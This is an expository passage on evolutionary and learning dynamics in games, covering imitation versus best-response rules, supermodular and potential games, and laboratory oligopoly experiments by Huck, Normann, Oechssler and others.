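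In the stag hunt, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1), which is positive above 1/3 and negative below it. Best responders move in the same direction from every starting point, so the two rules lead to the same outcome. They differ in speed, because copying is slow when the payoffs are nearly equal or when few people use the better action.

The equation also implies that the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ grows at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ. If action i always earns less than j by at least some fixed amount, this ratio shrinks to zero and i dies out. Once these dominated actions are rare enough, the actions removed in the second round of elimination also earn less than some alternative, so they die out too. If there are finitely many actions and all are in use at the start, proportional imitators therefore end up within Milgrom and Roberts's bounds. In the price game, the randomly paired firms end up charging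 4.

### Actions that nobody uses

The condition that all actions are in use at the start is essential. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, give an example with these payoffs:

| | Other uses 1 | Other uses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent uses 2** | 3 | 1 |

Action 2 always earns 1 more than action 1, so the game trivially has increasing differences, and its only equilibrium is for everyone to use action 2. But if everyone uses action 1, imitators stay there because nobody is using action 2 for them to copy. A tiny group using action 2 is enough to change this. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of action 2 users to action 1 users grows in proportion to eᵗ, so action 2 reaches half the population after 4.6 units of time if it starts at 1%, and after 13.8 if it starts at one in a million.

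More generally, proportional imitators are at rest whenever all the actions in use earn the same payoff. Such a state is an equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only those actions, but in the full game an unused action may earn more.

Zino and colleagues prove that in potential games, imitators always approach the equilibria of the game restricted to the actions they start with. If every action is in use at the start, these are the Nash equilibria of the full game. The result covers any rule of pairwise copying under which users of the worse of two actions switch to the better one more readily than the reverse. The proof has three steps:

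1. The potential function never falls, and it rises unless all actions in use earn the same. The population therefore approaches states where they do.
2. If such a state is not an equilibrium, some unused action would earn more than the actions in use. Near that state, the potential is higher wherever at least a few agents use one of the best unused actions.
3. An action in use at the start never disappears completely in finite time. A population that kept coming back ever closer to such a state would therefore have to approach it from a higher potential, which is impossible because the potential can't fall.

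In the stag hunt, x² + (1 − x)²/2 is a potential function. Its slope is 3x − 1, the difference between the two payoffs, so the function is lowest at x = 1/3 and rises towards both ends. Any two-action payoff table gives a potential function, as in the technology games with mutual influence.

With three actions, a game can have a potential function but not increasing differences. Suppose people choose among three standards and earn 1, 2 or 3, depending on the standard, when they meet someone who uses the same one, and 0 otherwise. However we rank the standards, moving from the lowest to the middle one raises a person's payoff against users of the middle one but not against users of the highest, so the game doesn't have increasing differences. It does have a potential function, so imitators converge. The game has seven equilibria, including one where the standards have shares of 6/11, 3/11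 and 2/11, but only the three in which everyone uses the same standard are stable.

Even in a large population, people may compare themselves mainly with others like them. Suppose half the population is a community that hunts stag and the other half is a community that hunts hare. Stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters 3.5, but if the communities never compare payoffs, each sees only its own action, so neither changes. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2020) extends the convergence result to communities that are all connected, directly or indirectly, and influence each other equally. Such networks can have rest points that don't exist in a single mixed population. The result guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium if all actions are in use at the start and the Nash equilibria are isolated and use every action.

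### Best responders who make mistakes

The potential argument does not cover supermodular games that have no potential function. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved a convergence result for these games in 2007, according to Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2022) in *A Deterministic Approximation Approach to the Continuum Logit Dynamic*. The result applies to a large population playing a supermodular game with finitely many actions. The agents best respond with some randomness, so no action disappears for good, and they approach a noisy version of an equilibrium within a finite time.

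The logit rule is the standard example. An agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(F/η), where F is the action's payoff and η is the amount of noise. The odds of choosing a higher action over a lower one depend only on the difference between their payoffs. With increasing differences, these odds don't fall when others move up, so the rule remains monotone in this probabilistic sense.

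In the stag hunt with η = 0.25, the population settles at either 2.4% or almost 100% stag hunters, and the dividing line between the two falls from 33.3% to about 23.5%. With η = 0.5, only one rest point remains, at about 98%, because random choices alone produce enough stag hunters to make hunting stag worthwhile.

Lahkar and colleagues extend the convergence result to actions that can take any value in an interval, but only for the logit rule. They note that such results apply to finite periods. Over a much longer time, chance can move a finite population from one equilibrium to another, as in the oligopoly models with rare experiments, but the move may take too long to matter for economic predictions.

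### Three actions and different destinations

Best responders and proportional imitators always move in the same direction when there are two actions, but they may not when there are three. Suppose people use an old standard, a new one or a poor hybrid, which ranks between the two in the action order. The table gives a person's payoff from one encounter.

| | Other uses old | Other uses hybrid | Other uses new |
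|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses old** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Uses hybrid** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Uses new** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving from old to hybrid lowers the payoff by 11 against old or hybrid and by 10 against new. Moving from hybrid to new raises the payoff by 10 against old or hybrid and by 11 against new. The game therefore has increasing differences.

Suppose 20% start with the old standard, 40% with the hybrid and 40% with the new one. The old standard earns 0.6 and the new one 0.4, so best responders adopt the old one. This reduces the new standard's share, so the old one remains the best response and eventually everyone uses it.

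Proportional imitators behave differently because their payoffs also affect how quickly they leave an action. Hybrid users earn so little that they soon copy almost anyone they meet. Two thirds of the people with another standard use the new one, so by the time the hybrid has nearly disappeared, about two thirds of the whole population use it. The new standard then earns more, and everyone ends up with it. As the hybrid's payoff falls further, the share of starting points from which the two rules lead to different standards approaches a quarter.

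Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, shows that if all actions are in use, imitators who copy only the most profitable action follow the same path as best responders, but at a different speed. Golman also cites earlier work with Scott Page on three-action coordination games in which best responders and proportional imitators reach different equilibria from nearly every starting point.

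Mixing the two kinds of copying can lead to a third equilibrium. In one of Golman's games with five actions, copying only the best action leads everyone to action 2 from almost every starting point, while proportional copying leads to action 3. If agents sometimes use one rule and sometimes the other, they end up at action 4, even if they use one of the rules only rarely. These results hold when the payoff differences in the game are large enough. One very bad action makes another attractive at first, and small differences in how quickly agents leave each action determine how many still use each one when that attraction fades.

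### Copying rules that keep dominated actions alive

Proportional imitators eliminate dominated actions because they meet users of each action in proportion to their share of the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat divide copying into selecting an action to consider and then deciding whether to adopt it. If selection favours rare or common actions, a strictly dominated action can survive.

Suppose action 1 always earns 1 and action 2 always earns 0.8. A revising agent looks at a random person. If that person uses the same action as the agent, the agent learns little and looks at a second person. When the agent finds someone using the other action, it switches with a probability proportional to that person's earnings.

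A user of action 1 considers action 2 with probability x₂ + x₁x₂ = x₂(1 + x₁), and a user of action 2 considers action 1 with probability x₁(1 + x₂). The flows in the two directions are therefore

- from 1 to 2: 0.8 · x₁x₂(1 + x₁)
- from 2 to 1: x₁x₂(1 + x₂)

The flows between the two actions are equal when 0.8(1 + x₁) = 1 + x₂, which gives x₂ = 1/3. If both actions are in use at the start, a third of the population ends up using action 2, even though it is dominated. When action 2 is rare, most users of action 1 look twice, which makes them almost twice as likely to find someone using action 2. This more than makes up for its lower payoff. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that action 2 survives under this rule whenever it earns more than half as much as action 1. If agents look up to m times, it only needs to earn more than 1/m as much.

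Favouring common actions can have a stronger effect. Suppose an agent looks at two others and considers switching only if neither uses the agent's current action. With the same payoffs, if more than 5/9 of the population start with the dominated action, everyone ends up using it.

The dominance argument behind Milgrom and Roberts's bounds fails for both rules. This game is supermodular and its bounds meet at action 1, but part or all of the population stays at action 2. The agents who stay there do not follow adaptive dynamics, because they keep choosing an action that is dominated given recent play.

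Copying can now depart far from best response even in the stag hunt, which has only two actions and one payoff table. If hunters look up to twice, as in the first example, the share hunting stag grows whenever it is between about 11.8% and 65.1%. A population that starts with 20% stag hunters therefore ends up with about 65%, whereas best responders starting from the same share would all end up hunting hare. At 65%, stag earns 5.2 and hare 4.3, and hunters keep switching in both directions at equal rates.

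These agents can adopt actions that earn less than their own. If agents switch only to actions that earn more, a dominated action dies out in any two-action game, but Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that it can survive in some games with four actions. They start with a three-action game in which play cycles forever, and add an exact copy of the third action. A rule that favours rare actions equalises the two copies' shares. Reducing one copy's payoff slightly then makes that copy strictly dominated, but its share hardly changes if the reduction is small enough. The cycling is necessary because, under these rules, if play starts with all actions in use, it can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. The original three-action game has no pure equilibrium, so it isn't supermodular, and the proof doesn't show that agents who compare payoffs can violate the bounds in a supermodular game.

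Letting agents discover unused actions does not solve the problem. Under the Smith dynamic, an agent picks an action at random from all actions and adopts it with a probability proportional to the gain. Unused actions can then appear, but an agent is as likely to consider a rare action as a common one. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that this rule and many similar ones also let dominated actions survive in some games.

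### When people have different payoffs

If people have different payoff tables, two people who take the same action can earn different amounts. Imitators are then comparing people again, however large the population is.

Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, study finite groups in which each agent interacts with all the others and copies the highest earner. In one example, 100 agents, each with one of four payoff tables, choose whether to cooperate. Starting from the same 35 cooperators, the group settles in some runs, while in others the number of cooperators keeps moving between 37 and 63. Groups always settle if everyone plays a coordination game or everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma, so lasting swings require some agents who gain by differing from the majority.

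Finite groups that also contain best responders can swing forever too. Each best responder is either a conformist, who takes an action when enough others do, or a nonconformist, who takes it when few enough others do. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* proves that the size of these swings tends to zero as the population grows. In the paper's main example, people repeatedly decide whether to stay enrolled for a free flu shot.

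| Group | Share of population | Enrols when |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators | 69% | The highest earner is enrolled |
| Nonconformists, type 1 | 11% | At most 60.5% are enrolled |
| Nonconformists, type 2 | 5% | At most 31.8% are enrolled |
| Nonconformists, type 3 | 3% | At most 28.6% are enrolled |
| Conformists | 12% | At least 28.1% are enrolled |

When enrolment is near 28.6%, the conformists and the first two types of nonconformist, who together make up 28% of the population, want to be enrolled. People with the payoffs of type 3 earn the most near this point, whichever choice they make, so imitators switch at the same level as type 3. Both groups want to enrol when enrolment is just below 28.6% and to leave when it is just above. Enrolment stays at 28.6% if about 0.6% of the population, drawn from these two groups, is also enrolled. In a population of 100, that is less than one person,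 so enrolment keeps fluctuating around this level. The fluctuations are smaller in simulations with 200 and 400 people.

The general proof compares the finite population with a continuous one:

1. Each revision changes enrolment by at most 1/N, where N is the population size. The average effect of these revisions gives a rule for how the shares move in continuous time. At a tie the rule allows a range of movements, because agents may choose either action.
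2. The random order of revisions adds noise, which averages out as N grows. Over any fixed period, a large population therefore stays close to a path that the continuous rule allows.
3. A theorem by Gregory Roth and William Sandholm extends this to the long run. As N grows, the population spends almost all its time near states to which continuous paths keep returning.
4. All continuous paths converge to rest points, so these are the only such states. To show this, the proof mostly follows a single number, the total share of the population that uses one of the two actions.

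A population of any given size may still swing forever, occasionally by a large amount. By the theorem, the share of time spent in large swings approaches zero as the population grows.

The proof assumes that payoffs are linear in the share of people taking an action and that the shares of the groups stay fixed as the population grows. Three further conditions exclude coincidences:

- No group or relevant combination of groups has a share exactly equal to a threshold or to a point where the highest payoffs from the two actions are equal.
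- If such a point is also some type's threshold, that type earns the highest payoff from both actions there, as type 3 does in the example.
- No type's payoff from one action is the same, at every level of enrolment, as any type's payoff from the other action.

Without the last condition, the highest payoffs from the two actions could be equal over a range of shares. Imitators would then have no reason to prefer either action, and some continuous paths would fluctuate forever. Without the other two conditions, the population may have additional rest points, or the stability of its rest points may change.

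The flu-shot example suggests that large swings in real enrolment would probably have outside causes, such as new outbreaks or supply problems, provided that people revise one at a time, as the theorem also assumes. If everyone instead receives a reminder on the same day and reconsiders at once, enrolment can cycle forever, whatever the population size. Starting from zero, it goes to 19%, 88%, 81%, 12% and back to 19%, then repeats. At 19%, for example, an enrolled nonconformist of type 3 earns the most, so all the imitators enrol together.

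### Copying only the highest earners

*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) proves a similar result for populations consisting only of imitators. Payoffs can now be any polynomial function of the share x of the population using action A. The proof requires that wherever the highest payoffs from A and B are equal, each comes from a single type, and that the two payoff curves cross there rather than just touch. It also requires that when nearly everyone uses the same action, that action has the highest payoff.

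In an example with six types, the highest payoff from A exceeds the highest payoff from B when x is between 1.8% and 50.9% or above 65.6%. In a large population that starts at x = 35%, everyone who revises therefore chooses A until x reaches 50.9%, and chooses B just above that level. In simulations with 40, 80, 160 and 320 agents, the swings around 50.9% become smaller as the population grows.

Part of the reason is that in a small population, the agents who would earn the most from an action may all happen to be using the other one. When the share using A is near 50.9%, the highest earners from B are type 4 agents, who make up an eighth of the population. A population of 40 has only five of them. If each uses A with probability 0.509, independently of the others, there is about a 3% chance that all five do. Nobody then sees how much type 4 could earn from B, and imitators may keep switching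 to A after its share passes 50.9%. In a population of 320, type 4 has 40 agents, and the chance that they all use A is about one in 500 billion.

This population settles, but it does not behave like best responders. The rest point at 50.9% depends only on what type 1 earns from A and what type 4 earns from B. Since all imitators follow the same highest earner, about 50.9% of every type uses A, whatever that type's own payoffs are. For type 6, a quarter of the population, A is worth 1.44 and B only 0.10, but almost half of its members use B. About half the whole population would earn more by switching. Best responders who start from the same 35% settle at 62.5%, where nobody wants to switch.

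Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave open whether the swings also vanish when there are more than two actions.

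## What people do in the laboratory

Adaptive learners end up within Milgrom and Roberts's bounds, while firms that copy their most profitable rival can settle outside them. Which result applies to real people depends on how they revise their actions. Economists have studied this by paying volunteers to play such games for many rounds. Some experiments test whether groups come closer to equilibrium when the game is supermodular. Others vary what players see to find out whether they best-respond or copy.

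### A game with an adjustable threshold

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, used a game in which a single number decides whether the payoffs are supermodular. The game, called the compensation mechanism, is meant to make a factory take account of the harm it does to a neighbour. The factory announces a price p₁, which the neighbour will receive for each unit the factory produces. At the same time, the neighbour announces p₂, the tax the factory will pay on each unit. The factory then sees both prices and chooses its output x. Their payoffs, in points, are

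- factory: 24x − x²/80 − p₂x − α(p₁ − p₂)²
- neighbour: p₁x − x²/40 − β(p₁ − p₂)²

The last term in each payoff is a penalty for announcing different prices. In equilibrium both announce 16 and the factory produces 320, which maximises their combined payoff. Changing α or β doesn't affect this equilibrium.

The factory's best announcement always matches the neighbour's, because p₁ affects the factory's payoff only through the penalty. For the neighbour, each extra point of tax cuts output by 40 units, and each lost unit costs it p₁ in compensation, so a higher p₁ makes raising the tax less attractive. The penalty has the opposite effect. The cross-partial of the neighbour's payoff is therefore 2β − 40, and the game is supermodular only if β is at least 20. Below 20, the factory's best response rises with the neighbour's price, while the neighbour's best response falls as the factory's price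 rises. Reversing the order of one player's prices doesn't help, because it only changes which of the two best responses falls.

The players were 324 students in 27 sessions of 60 rounds each. Each session had six factories and six neighbours, and a computer paired them at random in every round. The players announced whole-number prices from 0 to 40 and knew both payoff functions. The table shows the neighbour's best response to two prices, followed by results from the last 20 rounds of the sessions with α = 20.

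| β | Best response to 10 | Best response to 20 | Factories within 1 of 16 | Neighbours within 1 of 16 | Share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 14 | 29.8% | 30.2% | 82.5% |
| 18 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 45.6% | 60.6% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 47.8% | 57.8% | 90.3% |
| 40 | 14.5 | 17 | 44.2% | 65.0% | 95.7% |

Players who chose at random would be within 1 of the equilibrium price about 7% of the time. People did much better than that even when β was far below the threshold, and better still when β was 18 or more. The improvement at higher β is clearest for neighbours, whose best response depends on β. For factories, it is statistically significant only when we count prices of exactly 16.

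Behaviour did not change sharply at the threshold. Chen and Gazzale conclude that a game just below it performs as well as one above it, and that designers of such mechanisms needn't worry about reaching it exactly. This is probably because the incentives change gradually across the threshold. At β = 18, the neighbour's best response falls as the factory's price rises, but by only a third of a point when that price doubles from 10 to 20. The convergence theorems no longer apply below the threshold, but supermodularity is a sufficient condition for convergence, not a necessary one.

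The evidence that β = 18 works as well as β = 20 is not very strong, however. The share of factories announcing exactly 16 was 13.3% at 18 and 24.5% at 20, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064) with only four and five sessions. Sessions also varied a lot. At β = 20, the share of neighbours within 1 of equilibrium ranged from 22.5% in one session to 90% in another. Neighbours at 18 were somewhat slower in the early rounds than those at 20 or 40, but caught up later.

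### Why players chose 16

The theory explains less of this convergence than it seems to. Production in the experiment had to lie between 0 and 500 units, and these limits create equilibria that Chen and Gazzale's calculation leaves out. At β = 20, any common price from 0 to 3 or from 38 to 40 is also an equilibrium. If both announce 0, for example, the factory produces 500 units and the neighbour loses 6,250 points. If the neighbour moved to 16, the harm would fall, but the penalty would bring its total loss to 7,680. The lowest and highest equilibria are therefore at the two ends of the price range, so Milgrom and Roberts's bounds do not rule out any price.

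Players' starting point helps to explain why they still moved towards 16. At β = 20, the neighbour's best response is 16 whenever the factory announces a price from 4 to 37. In the first round, more than 40% of players in each role announced 20, so best responders would then have moved to 16.

A higher β also makes the penalty more noticeable, so players may have tried to match each other's prices without thinking about best responses. Chen and Gazzale tested this on the neighbours, for whom matching is generally the best response only at a price of 16. A model in which neighbours mostly best-respond to a forecast of the factory's price predicted their choices better than one in which they mostly match it. Neighbours matched less often when β was 0, but the higher cost of matching accounted for the difference.

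Chen and Gazzale fitted three learning models to the data to see what might happen beyond 60 rounds. In the best-fitting model, players keep a running estimate of what each price earns and choose the price with the highest estimate, with some random variation. In simulations of 500 rounds, the share of neighbours within 1 of equilibrium reached 57% at β = 0, 87% at 18, 83% at 20 and 93% at 40, so more time alone did not remove the disadvantage of the game at β = 0, which is far below the threshold.

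Chen and Gazzale also cite a 1998 experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker in which two firms choose quantities. This game is supermodular after the usual reversal. When it had a single, stable equilibrium, players found it after a few rounds. When it had an unstable equilibrium in the middle and two more at the edges, players did not settle at any of the three. This outcome is consistent with the theorems.

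### Quantity setters who converge anyway

Groups can also converge in games that are far from supermodular. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, compared price and quantity competition between four firms with the same costs and underlying demand. The 96 players stayed in fixed groups for 40 rounds, with six groups in each of four versions of the experiment. They knew the market conditions and could use a calculator that gave the best response to any average choice by their rivals.

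In the price game, a firm's best response is about 22.4 plus 0.43 times its rivals' average price. The game is supermodular, and repeated best responses converge to 39.25. In the quantity game, the best response is 149 minus the rivals' average quantity. As with three firms, no reversal of the order makes this game supermodular, and best responders who revise at the same time can alternate forever between 60 and 89.

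The table shows average choices over the last 20 rounds. In one version, players saw only the average of their rivals' choices. In the other, they also saw each rival's choice and profit.

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Outcome if all copy the best | Saw only rivals' average | Also saw each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 74.5 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 83.4 |
| Price | 39.25 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 |

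When players saw only averages, those in the quantity game came at least as close to equilibrium as those in the price game. In the last five rounds, the average was 74.2 in the quantity game and 41.9 in the price game. Players in the quantity game were still closer to equilibrium when both results are converted into prices or both into quantities. This comparison gives no sign that complementarity helps people find an equilibrium.

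One reason is that people move only part of the way to their best response. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, studied four firms that sell an identical product at a price of 100 minus total output, with a unit cost of 1. When players knew the market conditions but saw only their rivals' total output, they moved on average about 43% of the way to their best response, after allowing for a tendency to follow the average.

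Suppose all four firms produce one unit more than in equilibrium. Each firm's best response is then 1.5 units below equilibrium, so if they all adjusted fully, the error would grow every round. If they instead move only 43% of the way to their best response, they end up just 0.075 units below equilibrium.

In this experiment, players also had to keep their previous quantity in a third of rounds on average. In theory, this rule alone makes best response converge, because sometimes only one firm can change its quantity. But Huck and colleagues report finding no significant difference in another experiment, where everyone could always revise. Players' caution seems to produce much of the convergence that the theorems derive from supermodularity.

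### Output when players see rivals' profits

The 1997 experiment mainly studied information, varying how much its 120 players knew about the market and about each other. They played in groups of four for 40 rounds. Total output is 79.2 in equilibrium and 99 at the competitive (Walrasian) level, where Vega-Redondo's imitators end up. It would be 49.5 if the firms maximised their joint profit.

| What players knew about the market | What they saw each round | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
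|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only that conditions were stable and the same for all, and that price falls with output | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
| Nothing | Only their own profit | 93.6 |

Showing rivals' profits to players who knew the market raised output by about 9 units. Taking away most of their knowledge of the market, so they could no longer calculate best responses, brought output close to the competitive level. In the fourth version, most groups lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect the players had trouble understanding the situation.

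The players in the last row also came near the competitive level, but they could not have copied anyone, because they saw only their own profit. An average near that level therefore doesn't show that players copied each other, and we need to look at individual choices to find out whether they did.

Huck and colleagues estimated how far players moved towards their best response, the output of the most profitable firm and the rivals' average. Among the 24 players who knew the market and saw each rival's profit, 16 moved at least partly towards their best response, 11 towards the average and 6 towards the most profitable firm. Only two went all the way to their best response. Players who saw profits but knew little about demand were influenced most by the most profitable firm, and on average moved about 44% of the way towards its output.

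The later experiment supports this more strongly for quantities than for prices. In the quantity game, showing individual profits significantly raised output, and every group that saw them produced more than every group that didn't. In this version, 50% of choices were within a tenth of the most profitable firm's quantity, and only 32% were that close to the best response. In the price game, seeing profits had no significant effect on the average price. There, 64% of choices were close to the best response and 60% to the most profitable firm's price, so it is hard to tell which rule players followed.

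Huck and colleagues suggest that players notice more easily that copying reduces their profits when they set prices than when they set quantities. Copying the most profitable firm usually means cutting one's price, which obviously lowers the profit on each unit. In the quantity game it means producing more, and the resulting fall in the market price is less obvious.

Other experiments agree only in part. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, gave groups of three firms different information to encourage them to copy the most successful firm, to follow a firm that sets a good example for the group, or to form beliefs about their rivals and respond to them. In theory, these rules lead to the competitive, the collusive and the Nash outcome, respectively, and the results largely fit. According to Huck and colleagues, though, the increase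 in output from showing rivals' profits was not statistically significant, and total output never exceeded the Nash level. Bigoni, in *What Do You Want To Know?*, let players choose which information to look at, recorded their choices, and found that they learned mainly by best response.

### Copying opponents or copying peers

The players in these experiments could see only the firms they competed with. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, separated the people players compete with from the people they can copy. In groups of three, players chose one of five actions, representing outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. The price was 120 minus total output, and there were no costs. The players didn't know this and saw the actions only as the letters a to e. The equilibrium output is 30 per player, and the competitive output is 40.

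The 162 players were divided into populations of nine and played 60 rounds. Each player had one of three roles, and in every round the computer split each population into three new groups with one player from each role. Some players saw the actions and payoffs of their two opponents. Others saw those of the two players who had the same role in the other groups, and a third set of players saw both.

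Suppose everyone produces 30 and earns 900, and one player switches to 36. That player now earns 864, while the two opponents earn 720. Opponents who see this will copy the higher output. Players in the same role elsewhere still earn 900, so they won't copy a switch that reduced earnings to 864. Imitate-the-best therefore leads to 40 when people observe their opponents, but to the equilibrium when they observe their peers, as it does in large populations of randomly paired firms.

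| Players saw | Average output, all rounds | Simulated imitators | Choices that copied the highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 33.0 | 37.7 | 59.3% |
| Both | 31.7 | 33.6 | 55.4% |
| Peers in the same role | 30.3 | 30.3 | 48.2% |

The simulated players copied the highest earner 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Real players' outputs were in the predicted order, and the differences between the three conditions were statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulation. If the players' choices had been unrelated to what they saw, about 35% would have matched the highest earner's action. About a tenth of players matched it more than 80% of the time. Players were more likely to copy when the other person's payoff was further above their own.

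The figure of 30.3 is not good evidence of convergence to equilibrium, because players who chose among the five actions with equal probability would produce 29.8 on average. The variance of individual outputs was 54, close to the 57 expected from such random choices. The difference between the conditions is more informative, because random choice can't explain why players who saw their opponents produced more.

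Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that whom people imitate matters more than exactly how they do it. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that knowing what information players have can help us judge which theorem is relevant. Players who know the payoffs but see only totals or averages can't copy a successful rival, and most move towards their best response, so results about adaptive dynamics are the natural starting point. For players who see their opponents' profits but can't calculate their own best response, Vega-Redondo's theorem gives the better prediction. When players have both kinds of information, some best-respond and some copy, as in the mixed groups on networks. None of these experiments found a group in which everyone followed one rule exactly.

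### After 1,200 rounds

The rule people follow can also change with time. Most oligopoly experiments last 40 to 60 rounds, but in 2015 Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets with two or three firms for 1,200 rounds. Players saw each firm's output and profit but did not know how profits depended on output. In the first 25 to 50 rounds, the markets were very competitive, as in earlier experiments. Then output slowly fell, and the firms became more and more collusive.

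In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. Each round lasted four seconds, and the groups stayed the same throughout. The price was again 100 minus total output, with a unit cost of 1. The table gives the average output per firm.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
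| Rounds 401–800 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Joint profit maximum | 24.75 | 12.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 33 | 19.8 |
| Competitive level | 49.5 | 24.75 |

The average for two firms combines three pairs that sustained the output maximising joint profit and three that settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the groups of four colluded permanently. Three stayed near the competitive level, and the decline in average output stopped after about 600 rounds.

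Neither theory predicts the collusive pairs' output of 24.75 per firm. Imitation leads to 49.5, and adaptive learning leads to 33, the only equilibrium of the two-firm game, which is supermodular once one firm's output is ordered in reverse. A firm whose rival keeps producing 24.75 would earn most by producing 37.1, so two firms that both stay at 24.75 are not adaptive learners in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. Their theorem doesn't cover firms that restrict output so that their rival will do the same.

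Players could also reach low output without any such plan. Huck and colleagues simulated firms that keep changing their output in the same direction while their profit rises and reverse when it falls. If all the firms happen to cut output together, all their profits rise, so they keep cutting. Four such firms ended up producing about 14.4 each, close to the joint profit maximum. But in the experiment, groups of four who saw only their own profit produced far more, at least within 40 rounds.

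Changing the number of firms also changes their incentives, so more collusion between two firms than among four does not by itself show that four find it harder to coordinate. In the markets of Oechssler and colleagues, each of two firms earns 136 more per round by colluding than in the Nash equilibrium, and a firm that cheats for one round gains a further 153. With four firms, these amounts are 221 and 345, so the gain from colluding is smaller relative to the gain from cheating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports the usual result that smaller markets collude more, but the difference disappeared when the experiment changed the number of firms and kept the incentives constant.
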